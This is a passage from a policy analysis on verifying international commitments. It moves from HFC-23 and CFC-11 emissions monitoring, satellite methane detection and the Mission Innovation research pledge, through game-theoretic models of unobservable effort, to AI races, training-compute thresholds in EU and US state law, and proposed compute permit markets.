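A plant's operator can also under-report emissions without lying. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes an operator who measures the main vent four times a year. If the HFC-23 is going to the incinerator all four times, the operator records zero and misses whatever escapes at other times. Another operator may monitor only the vents listed in the plant's permit and miss HFC-23 that leaves the plant dissolved in the hydrochloric acid it sells as a co-product and then escapes from a customer's tank. A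 reviewer who reads only the paperwork would find nothing wrong in either case.

China's deputy environment minister Xu Bijiu said the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years, as 张 (2026) reports in *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre*. The air measurements don't rule out that most of this destruction happened. China generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023, and scientists attribute 5,600 tonnes of emissions to the east of the country. At most, then, about 13,600 tonnes stayed out of the air, and any emissions from the rest of China would lower that figure. Global emissions equal about 1.1% of HCFC-22 production, roughly half of what they would be if plants vented all their HFC-23, whereas reports imply between 0.1% and 0.3%.

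Plants therefore most likely destroy a good deal of HFC-23, but less than governments report. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, reach much the same conclusion about the shortfall. The Scientific Assessment Panel is more cautious and does not rule out an unknown source.

### What governments did with the finding

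The treaty's secretariat doesn't investigate such discrepancies on its own initiative. Its head, Megumi Seki, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that the destruction countries report is "taken at the face value". The treaty doesn't define "practicable", and Seki said the secretariat regards a country as having done what was practicable if it reports some destruction at each plant. At the time, no country was under investigation for non-compliance. On this reading, even a perfect measurement at Gosan couldn't show that China had broken the rules, because the treaty sets no target for emissions.

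Governments have discussed the gap at successive annual meetings. In November 2025 they asked for updated reports and invited producers to explain their methods (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/2*). Four parties sent further information. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments encouraged one another to share emissions estimates from air measurements, again voluntarily, and asked the scientists for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but couldn't agree on the arrangements for host countries and took no decision.

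In December 2025 China's environment ministry issued a technical standard for how HCFC-22 plants must calculate and report their HFC-23 emissions. It took effect on 1 March 2026. The ministry had circulated a draft two years earlier, and a Chinese scientist who contributed to it told Inside Climate News that companies were still complaining. International attention may have helped get the standard adopted. The latest air measurements cover 2024, so they can't show whether the standard works.

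### CFC-11, where emissions did fall

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol has banned nearly all production of it worldwide since 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, but with no new supply, the amount in the air should decline steadily.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) showed that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The problem was easy to overlook because the concentration was still falling. But the slower decline meant that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, while governments reported almost no production.

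Matthew Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) used readings from Gosan and a Japanese island station, and found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found illegal plants in China that made CFC-11 for foam producers. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level, both in eastern China and globally.

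The number of sources can't explain why this worked for CFC-11 and not for HFC-23. HFC-23 should have been easier on that count, because it comes mostly from a few large plants with known addresses, whereas CFC-11 came from makers who were hiding. Nor could scientists locate the CFC-11 emissions much more completely, since in both cases they could attribute only about half of the problem, or less, to eastern China.

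The clarity of the CFC-11 ban is a better explanation. Making CFC-11 for foam is illegal, so an investigator who finds a factory doing it needs no evidence about quantities. But a factory that releases HFC-23 may be within the rules. To prove a violation, an inspector has to know how much HFC-23 the factory generated, how much it burned and how much it could practicably have burned.

Enforcement mattered too, and China had less to lose by enforcing the CFC-11 ban, because it could treat the makers as criminals who had deceived the state. Admitting to large HFC-23 emissions would mean saying that licensed companies, some of which had received subsidies to destroy the gas, had supplied wrong figures that the government then passed on to the UN. This is an inference about China's motives. CFC-11 had both a clear rule and a willing government, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

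A clear limit is possible for HFC-23 as well. American rules allow a plant to emit HFC-23 equal to no more than 0.1% of the chemical it sets out to make, and the EPA reported that no plant exceeded this in 2023. Outsiders can't check that report as they can China's, because there are no estimates from air measurements for the United States after 2019.

### Methane and carbon dioxide from space

A station like Gosan can usually trace emissions only to a region, but satellites can trace large methane leaks to a particular valve. Sunlight passes through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths along the way, so where there is more methane, less light reaches the satellite at those wavelengths. A leak appears as a plume of dimmer pixels stretching downwind.

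To turn that picture into a rate, analysts add up the extra methane in the plume and estimate how quickly the wind carries it away:

leak rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

If a plume 2 km long contains 500 kg of extra methane and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the source is releasing 0.75 kg a second, or 2.7 tonnes an hour. If the wind is actually half as fast, the source is releasing half as much. Analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model rather than measure it on site, and the wind speed is often the largest source of error.

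No single instrument both covers the whole world and finds small leaks. The limits below are approximate and hold in good conditions, over bright, even ground and without cloud:

| Instrument | Coverage | Smallest methane leak it can usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI (European Space Agency) | Whole world daily, in pixels several kilometres wide | About 8 to 10 tonnes an hour |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | Most land every five days, in 20-metre pixels | 1 to 3 tonnes an hour |
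| GHGSat (Canadian company) | Chosen sites, in pixels of about 25 metres | 100 to 200 kg an hour |
| Tanager-1 (Planet and Carbon Mapper) | Chosen sites, in 30-metre pixels | 100 to 200 kg an hour |

Analysts often use TROPOMI to find a suspicious area and then examine it with a higher-resolution instrument. They still miss most small leaks, which can add up to a large share of a gas field's emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund built MethaneSAT to measure these diffuse emissions, but lost contact with it in June 2025, after about 15 months in orbit.

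Finding a leak doesn't oblige anyone to repair it. Through its Methane Alert and Response System, the UN Environment Programme looks for large plumes in satellite data and notifies the government and, where possible, the company. In its 2024 report *An Eye on Methane*, the programme reported substantive replies to about 1% of these alerts. A year later the share had risen to 12%. In Algeria, operators acted on an alert in 2024 and repaired a leak that satellite archives showed had been running since 1999. Companies can sell the methane they save, so a repair may partly pay for itself, whereas a plant gains nothing from burning HFC-23 unless somebody pays for it.

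National carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to check from space than single methane leaks. The air contains about 1.9 parts per million of methane, so a strong leak stands out. It contains more than 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a large city typically raises the average concentration in the air above it by around 1 part per million, or a quarter of one percent. If the city cut its emissions by 2% in a year, that increase would shrink by about 0.02 parts per million, far below the error of a single satellite measurement. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors but not a bias that affects them all.

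Plants make fossil fuel emissions even harder to measure from the air. Each year they absorb more than ten times as much carbon dioxide as people emit from fossil fuels, and plants and soils release most of it again. Satellites measure the carbon dioxide from all these sources together. A country's fossil fuel emissions also include those from millions of cars and boilers, each too small for a satellite to detect, and the wind mixes the country's emissions with its neighbours'.

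Satellites can measure emissions from some large single sources. In *Tracking CO2 emission reductions from space* (2022), Ray Nassar and colleagues used NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 instruments to track changes in emissions from the coal power station at Bełchatów in Poland. They could do this only when an instrument passed close by in clear weather. Japan launched another greenhouse gas satellite, GOSAT-GW, in 2025, and the European Union plans a group of satellites, CO2M, to map carbon dioxide plumes over much wider strips. These will help most with cities and power stations. For national fuel emissions, the sales and tax records behind an inventory are likely to remain more accurate than satellite measurements.

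### How air measurements answer the five questions

Air measurements give a result in tonnes of a gas, which people can add up and convert to CO2 equivalent just like inventory figures. They are most useful for the second question, whether outsiders can check a quantity without the party's help. The station that showed that China's figures were wrong is in South Korea, and China can't prevent the wind from carrying its emissions there.

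Atmospheric measurements are less reliable for assigning emissions to a party than for estimating the global total. The global total for HFC-23 is accurate to about 5%, but scientists can't say where more than half of it comes from. A government can make this harder by refusing to host stations or keeping their data private, and a foreign government can make it harder by ending its funding. NASA helps to fund five of AGAGE's 16 stations, and in 2025 the White House proposed halving the budget of the NASA division that provides the money.

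Hiding emissions of a long-lived gas like HFC-23 is close to impossible. A plant that vents it at night, when no inspector is present, still adds to the global concentration, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Methane emissions are easier to hide, because most of the satellites that detect them need daylight and clear skies. An operator who knew when the satellites passed overhead could delay planned venting until afterwards.

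An emitter therefore leaves physical evidence that it can't remove. This evidence has exposed false or incomplete reports, but it hasn't been enough to secure compliance. After more than a decade of measurements, most of the excess HFC-23 is still entering the air, and the treaty doesn't specify how much is allowed.

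## Clean-energy research: what happens when effort cannot be seen

Governments can hold one another to emissions limits because emissions leave traces in fuel records or in the air. They also fight climate change by funding research into cheaper batteries, solar panels and reactors, but the effort that goes into research is much harder to observe. A research budget shows how much a government spent, but not how hard its officials and scientists tried. This makes clean-energy research the closest equivalent in climate policy to AI safety effort. In 2015, a group of governments made a numerical promise about clean-energy research.

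### The pledge to double

Twenty countries started Mission Innovation on 30 November 2015, at the summit that produced the Paris Agreement. In the launch statement, each country said it "will seek to double" its public spending on clean-energy research and development over five years, and promised to publish information about that spending each year. Hannon (2016), in *Mission Impossible?*, put the combined target at $30 billion a year, up from about $15 billion.

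The pledge wasn't legally binding, and it set the same percentage increase for countries that had made very unequal efforts. Hannon calculated that since 1997 Japan had spent $828 of every million dollars of its GDP on energy research and the United Kingdom $110. If both doubled their spending, the UK would still be far below Japan's old rate.

Members also decided for themselves what to double. Mission Innovation (2019) reported that each member set its own baseline and supplied its own data. Australia left demonstration projects out of its baseline. Austria counted only its flagship projects, and spending on those nearly doubled within a year, from $18.9 million to $35.9 million. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects research budgets from its member governments, reports a much larger figure for Austria's total spending, and that figure rose by only 13% in five years.

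Japan promised to double a baseline of 45 billion yen, although it was already spending 280 billion yen on clean-energy research, according to *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019), a report by the American think tank ITIF. Doubling only the baseline would raise Japan's total spending by 16%, and the IEA data show an increase of 15%. Japan may therefore have technically kept its promise with only a small increase in its overall effort.

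### What the members achieved

In May 2019 Mission Innovation said its members were "on track" to double their spending. They had reported spending $4.6 billion a year more than their baselines. ITIF replied that this was only half of what they needed by then, and that the increase was $2.6 billion according to IEA data. It blamed the difference on the partial baselines. It also objected that China, which accounted for more than half the reported growth, had included $1.2 billion of extra spending on fossil-fuel technology other than carbon capture.

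The final account by Mission Innovation put the increase at $5.8 billion a year and named six countries among those that had doubled their spending. ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) used the IEA data to calculate how each country's whole clean-energy research budget had changed:

| Country listed as having doubled | Change in total spending, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +113% |
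| Canada | +56% |
| Netherlands | +54% |
| Japan | +15% |
| Norway | −1% |
| Chile | −52% |

Only the United Kingdom doubled its total. Six members, including Australia and Finland, spent less than before. ITIF's headline figure is an average increase of 16%, which gives Chile's $6 million the same weight as the United States' $9.3 billion. Members' combined spending rose by 27%. ITIF had campaigned for the doubling pledge and wants governments to spend more on research, but the larger figure is also far short of doubling.

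The pledge did have some effect. A 2022 study led by Jonas Meckling and Laura Diaz Anadon, which the University of Cambridge summarised, found that research spending rose significantly in eight major economies for at least three years after the launch. Government documents cited Mission Innovation as a reason. The researchers also found that competition with China's clean-energy industry had been raising budgets since well before 2015, so the pledge doesn't account for all of the growth.

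Members began a second phase in 2021 and dropped the doubling target.

### Research spending and the five questions

People can count research spending in dollars once they agree on exchange rates, inflation and what "clean" means. They can also easily assign it to a party, because they know which treasury paid. Research spending does worse on the other questions.

Outsiders can compare a government's pledge reports with its published budget or with the IEA's data, but the IEA also gets its figures from governments. Nothing measures research spending independently, the way a Korean station measures China's HFC-23 emissions. The United States, the biggest spender, stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015 and later stopped reporting to Mission Innovation.

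Research spending can be added up across countries, but a million dollars for a promising battery and a million for a reactor that nobody will build don't contribute equally to cutting emissions. A government can also easily meet its target only on paper, by choosing a low baseline or moving an existing programme into a category that counts.

### Five parties and a shared benefit

Mission Innovation's members could benefit from inventions that others had paid for, and they couldn't easily see which members were putting in less effort. A small model shows how these two problems combine.

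Suppose five parties can each put effort into something that helps them all, such as clean-energy research or AI safety. Every unit of effort is worth 1 to each of the five, whoever makes it. A party that makes effort e bears a cost of e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last:

a party's payoff = total effort of all five − e²/2

A party that considers only itself adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit to itself. At effort e, a little more costs e per unit and brings the party a benefit of 1 per unit, so it stops at 1. If all five parties do this, total effort is 5, and each party gets a benefit of 5 minus a cost of 0.5, or 4.5.

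If the five parties decide together, they count the benefit to all of them, which is 5 per unit of effort. Each then makes an effort of 5, so total effort is 25 and each party gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5.

Suppose one party secretly goes back to an effort of 1. The other four still supply 20, so the total is 21 and that party gets 21 − 0.5 = 20.5, while the payoff to each of the others drops to 8.5. Every party does better by cutting its effort to 1, whatever it expects the others to do, so all five cut their effort and end up with 4.5 each again.

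Bengt Holmström proved a more general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members produce something jointly and can't observe one another's work. If they divide the whole product among themselves, no rule for dividing it gets every member to work as hard as would be best for the group, because a member who works harder bears the whole burden of the extra effort and receives only part of the gain.

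One remedy is to fine every member if the joint result falls short. In the example, a fine of more than 8 would be enough, since a party gains 8 by cutting its effort. The money has to leave the group, because if the parties pool the fines and share them equally, everyone gets the fine back. Companies can bring in an owner to collect the fines, but sovereign states have no higher authority to do this.

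The members also have to be able to see the joint result. With AI safety, that result is mostly the absence of a catastrophe, and a year without one may be due to luck.

### Cheating or bad luck

Parties that deal with one another year after year can punish a party that breaks the agreement by reducing their own effort, without needing an outside enforcer. Suppose all five agree to make an effort of 5 each year until one of them does less, and an effort of 1 every year after that. If every violation is detected within a year, a party that violates the agreement gains 8 once and then loses 8 every year. It does better by complying as long as it values a benefit next year at least half as much as the same benefit today.

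Real monitoring is less reliable. In the IEA data, Spain's clean-energy research budget rose from $149 million in 2020 to $1,157 million in 2021. Another government can't tell from the totals alone whether Spain started a large new programme or changed what it counted.

Suppose the other parties have only a 50% chance each year of noticing a slip, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a year when nobody slips. Suppose also that each party values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The threat still deters cheating, but a false alarm ends the cooperation after ten years on average, even though every party was honest. The agreement is then worth as much to each party as a steady 8.7 a year, so false alarms remove nearly half of the gain from cooperating. If the chance of noticing a slip falls to 30%, parties gain by cheating and the agreement fails from the start.

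Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed the same problem in cartels in 1984. A cartel member can see the market price but not how much the other members sell. When the price drops, the cause may be cheating or just weak demand. The members still have to start a price war, because if they excused every drop, they could all cheat without being punished. Shorter price wars lose less profit when nobody has cheated, but they also deter cheating less.

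### Paying for what can be counted

Negotiators who can't see useful effort may be tempted to reward something nearby that they can see. To add such a proxy to the model, split each party's effort into a measured part, m, which does nothing for safety, and an unmeasured part, u, which does all the good. Both use the same staff and attention, so the cost depends on their sum:

cost = (m + u)²/2

Without an agreement, each party chooses m = 0 and u = 1 and gets 4.5, as before. Suppose the negotiators offer 5 for every measured unit. That would be the right price if measured effort were useful, because a unit of useful effort is worth 5 to the group. A party now earns 5 from a unit of m but only 1 from a unit of u, for the same effort, so it raises m to 5 and cuts u to 0.

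Nobody gets any safety, and each party bears a cost of 12.5. The rewards don't offset this cost for the group, since somebody has to pay them. The parties are on average 12.5 worse off than if nobody had done anything, whereas without an agreement each was 4.5 better off. No reward helps, because a reward below 1 changes nothing and a reward above 1 eliminates all the useful effort.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom drew this lesson for employment in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. A flat salary can then work better than a bonus. The same danger arises when companies promise to spend a given share of their resources on safety, or when developers can train a model to pass its safety tests.

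Rewarding a proxy can work if the two kinds of effort help each other. For example, keeping detailed logs may make it cheaper to find out why a model misbehaved. Suppose the cost is now m²/2 + u²/2 − mu/2, so that doing more of one kind makes the other cheaper:

| Reward per measured unit | Useful effort per party | Payoff per party, leaving out rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
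| 5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

A reward of 2 doubles the useful effort and leaves everyone better off. A reward of 5 produces more useful effort still, but the parties do so much paperwork to earn it that they would be better off with no reward. Negotiators therefore need to know whether the measured work supports the useful work or competes with it, and how strongly.

Mission Innovation may have had some of both. Member governments did raise research budgets for a while, and the pledge seems to have helped. But Chile and Norway are listed among the countries that doubled their spending although their totals fell, as would happen if they had moved money into the categories that counted. They may also have used different definitions, and Chile's budget is so small that a few grants could account for the change.

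### Capping the result instead

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a way to deal with effort that other countries can't observe, which Harstad developed in a 2012 model of climate agreements. Countries in the model get energy from fossil fuels, which cause emissions, and from clean technology, which requires investment. They can write limits on emissions into an agreement, but not levels of investment, because no government can verify everything that another does to support research.

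An example shows why this can be good enough. Suppose a country wants 10 units of energy, and falling short by x units costs it x²/2. Each unit of fossil energy causes one unit of emissions, and the agreement allows the country 5 units of emissions. Each unit of clean capacity costs 2.

| Clean capacity built | Total energy | Cost of falling short | Cost of capacity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
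| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The country does best by building 3 units of clean capacity. If it builds only 1, its costs rise by 2, but the other countries lose nothing because it still emits 5, so they don't need to monitor its investment. If they want it to invest more, they can tighten the limit. With a limit of 3, it does best by building 5 units.

Hidden effort is tolerable if the parties can measure the outcome it should produce and hold each party to a limit on that outcome. The limit has to be binding, and the rules on HFC-23 don't include a binding limit. It also has to apply to the right quantity, because parties will look for whatever makes it easier to meet. A limit on emissions pushes countries towards clean energy. A limit on training compute would likewise push developers to get more capability out of each operation, which doesn't make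 a model safer. Applying Harstad's solution directly to AI would require a limit on risk itself, which nobody can yet measure well enough.

This solution has a weakness even in climate policy, because limits expire and countries then have to negotiate new ones. A country that has built a lot of clean capacity can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. A government that expects this pressure will hesitate to invest before the talks. Harstad shows that a series of short agreements can therefore leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

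Longer agreements postpone the problem, but they commit countries to limits that may prove wrong. Harstad finds that the best length is shorter when the future is more uncertain. This makes long agreements hard to justify for AI, where a limit set for ten years might be badly out of date after two. He also discusses keeping the old limits in force until the parties agree on new ones. If the old limits are strict, a country that has not invested enters the talks in a weak position, so countries have a reason to invest beforehand.

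When others can copy an invention, the country that pays for it doesn't receive the full benefit, so it invests too little even under a binding limit. Harstad proposes stricter limits. AI safety research would often have the same problem, since a published method can also protect a rival's users.

### Who joins

The example has so far assumed that all five parties take part, but a party can also openly stay out, and even perfect monitoring cannot prevent that. If one of the five leaves, the remaining four count only the benefits to the four of them and make an effort of 4 each. The outsider makes an effort of 1 and gets 16 + 1 − 0.5 = 16.5, more than the 12.5 it got as a member. A second party would then gain by leaving too. The departures stop when three members are left. Each member then gets 6.5, and each of the two outsiders gets 10.5. Harstad notes that many standard models of climate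 agreements reach the same gloomy result, with no more than three members.

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012, final version 2016), Battaglini and Harstad found that hidden investment can make more countries join. In their model, members choose how long their agreement lasts. If nearly everyone joins, they sign a long agreement and avoid the hold-up problem. If an important country stays out, they sign a short one in the hope that it will join the next round. The short agreement brings back the hold-up problem, which makes staying out less attractive. If the agreement could cover investment, the threat of a short agreement would disappear and most countries would free-ride.

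This result depends on investment taking a long time to pay off. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) added to the model a second clean technology that countries can build quickly. If that technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem stops mattering and large agreements are no longer feasible. Some AI safety measures, such as filters on dangerous questions, are quick to add, while others, such as understanding how models work, may take many years, so it is unclear which version of the model would fit an AI agreement better.

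### Hidden information in AI races

Researchers have also modeled AI development itself as a race between rivals to be first with a powerful system. Two preliminary papers from 2022 examine what the rivals can and can't see. Both rely partly on computer calculations for chosen values, so they show what can happen under certain conditions, but not how likely it is.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two developers who differ in capability and choose how much safety to build in. More safety lowers the risk of a disaster but also the chance of winning. The hidden information is about capability. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities, because those who find they are closely matched choose less safety.

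Emery and colleagues found that this holds only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, and those who are close gain less by doing so. In this model, no situation is safer than one in which developers don't even know their own capability.

They also found moral hazard. In the earlier model, only the winner's carelessness could cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, each developer's care partly protects a world in which its rival has won, and a bitter rival puts little value on that. Take a developer that values a safe victory by its rival at a tenth of its own. By the researchers' formula for the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, it invests 45% less in safety when the loser's care matters as much as the winner's than when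 only the winner's care matters. (This assumes that it wasn't already choosing the maximum.)

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) reaches a more hopeful result. It models a bargain in which a lagging state stops its own research and the leading state shares some of its older discoveries in return. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to a similar bargain in which countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power.

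With full information, the deal sometimes works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three, the leader stops sharing because it has too little to fear from a race.

Stafford and Trager then assumed that the leader could not see whether the laggard was doing research in secret. The deal could still hold if the decisive breakthrough was probably far off or if accidents were likely or damaging. The laggard would have to pay for secret research and risk being exposed by an accident, but it could get the leader's discoveries for free by keeping its promise.

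In the reverse case, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. If one doesn't arrive, the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating or has found nothing new. The deal can still be worthwhile for both, but bad luck may end it, just as some cartels start price wars although nobody has cheated.

Rivals may therefore not need perfect monitoring to agree on who does research. However, under each of these deals, a party can see something to react to, such as an accident or a missed delivery. The states in the model also can't choose how carefully they do their research, so the result doesn't extend to a promise to put a given amount of effort into safety.

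## Training compute as the counted quantity: legal thresholds and tradable permits

Lawmakers want their strictest AI rules to cover the most dangerous models, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. Laws in the EU and three American states therefore use training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to decide which developers have extra duties. Some researchers propose going further, with tradable permits for training compute like those for carbon emissions.

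### Counting the operations

As with coal in an emissions inventory, most of the total comes from one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and nearly all of them are weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. Making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

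The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 followed by 24 zeros. The formula covers only pre-training, and it needs adjusting for the many newer models that use just some of their parameters for each token.

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware. Suppose it runs 16,000 chips for 69 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed, the total is again about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU accepts both methods, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An auditor with both figures can compare them, and a large difference suggests that one is incomplete.

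### What crossing a threshold triggers

Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well below California's 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that providers can contest the presumption. Regulators can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, and they have been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

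California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of these duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could therefore train a very large model and have only lighter duties.

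New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits, which check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. There is no federal equivalent. President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and his administration has created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed jurisdictions other than the United States and China and found none outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

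### Who counts, and what counts

Developers calculate their own training compute. In the EU, they have to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data with AI models and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to improve particular abilities. California's total also includes fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Many published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, so they may be lower than the legal total for the same model.

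The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to training compute, but some cases are awkward under any rule. A developer may generate far more synthetic data than it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the operations count twice if a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a failed experiment counts at all. It is also unclear when training ends if a model keeps learning while people use it. Regulators can settle such questions, but states may settle them differently, and developers will prefer the answers that keep them just below a threshold.

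### A carbon market for computing power

In February 2026, Joel Christoph proposed in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that governments manage compute as the EU manages carbon emissions. The EU caps total emissions from the industries in its trading system and issues permits up to the cap. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell permits to those that can't. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Christoph argues that compute suits such a market even better than carbon does, because cloud companies already meter, log and bill it.

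Under his proposal, a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and trade permits to use it. Independent evaluations would give each developer a risk multiplier, which would lower the number of permits it needs if its safeguards are strong and raise the number if they are weak. Auditors would make random checks, with escalating penalties for cheating.

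In an invented example, the regulator issues 100 permits a year, each covering 10^25 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. Two developers, Alder and Birch, buy 50 each.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 48 | 90 |
| Permits bought | 50 | 50 |

Alder sells its two spare permits to Birch. With 52 permits and a multiplier of 1.5, Birch can use only about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It can accept a smaller training run or improve its safeguards. If permits cost $5 million each, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 1 would save Birch 30 permits, worth $150 million, on its planned run. Birch would therefore save money if the improvement cost less than that.

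Birch could also gain $190 million by cheating and doing the full run without the other 38 permits. If auditors have a one in five chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $950 million for cheating to lose money on average. That is far above the fines in California's current law.

### What the multiplier has to measure

The compute in this example is fairly easy to count, but the multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 are hard to set. Evaluators would have to judge that each operation is nearly twice as risky under Birch's safeguards as under Alder's, which would require a single measure of safety effort that nobody has. They would also have to set each multiplier before training, when they can test only the developer's earlier models.

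An error in the multiplier changes how much compute the cap allows. If generous evaluators give both developers a multiplier of 0.5, the same 100 permits allow 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the intended total.

Christoph points out that bank regulators already face this kind of problem, because they use risk weights to decide how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers and found that the differences could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points. The ratings differed even though banks have long records of which borrowers defaulted, and AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

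Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reports. He expects trouble with developers who split up their work to stay below the threshold, but he thinks an imperfect price is better than none. His view is plausible if evaluators can at least tell good safeguards from bad ones. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a permit market, but its aim is to make AI more efficient and accessible rather than safer.

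### Why a FLOP is a less stable unit than a tonne

Companies can trade carbon permits freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. With compute, it matters who ends up with the permits, because a model's abilities tend to grow with the size of its own training run. Ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train are probably less dangerous than one that took 10^26. Christoph's cap limits only the total, so in the example Alder could buy all 100 permits and use them for a single run of more than 10^27 FLOP. Trading makes this more likely, since permits go to whoever will pay the most. A regulator would need a separate limit on individual runs.

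An operation also buys more capability each year, as developers find better methods and better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the pace. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. If these rates hold, a developer could match a 2024 model that took 10^25 FLOP with much less:

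| Year | FLOP needed if compute halves every 8 months | FLOP needed if efficiency rises fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 2027 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

By 2026, then, a developer could match a model at the EU's 2024 threshold of 10^25 operations with between an eighth and a sixteenth of the compute, and the EU would not presume that the new model posed a systemic risk. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed the fixed threshold with models well behind the best. The exchange rates between greenhouse gases also change, but slowly. The IPCC's 100-year figure for methane rose from 21 to 28 over 18 years.

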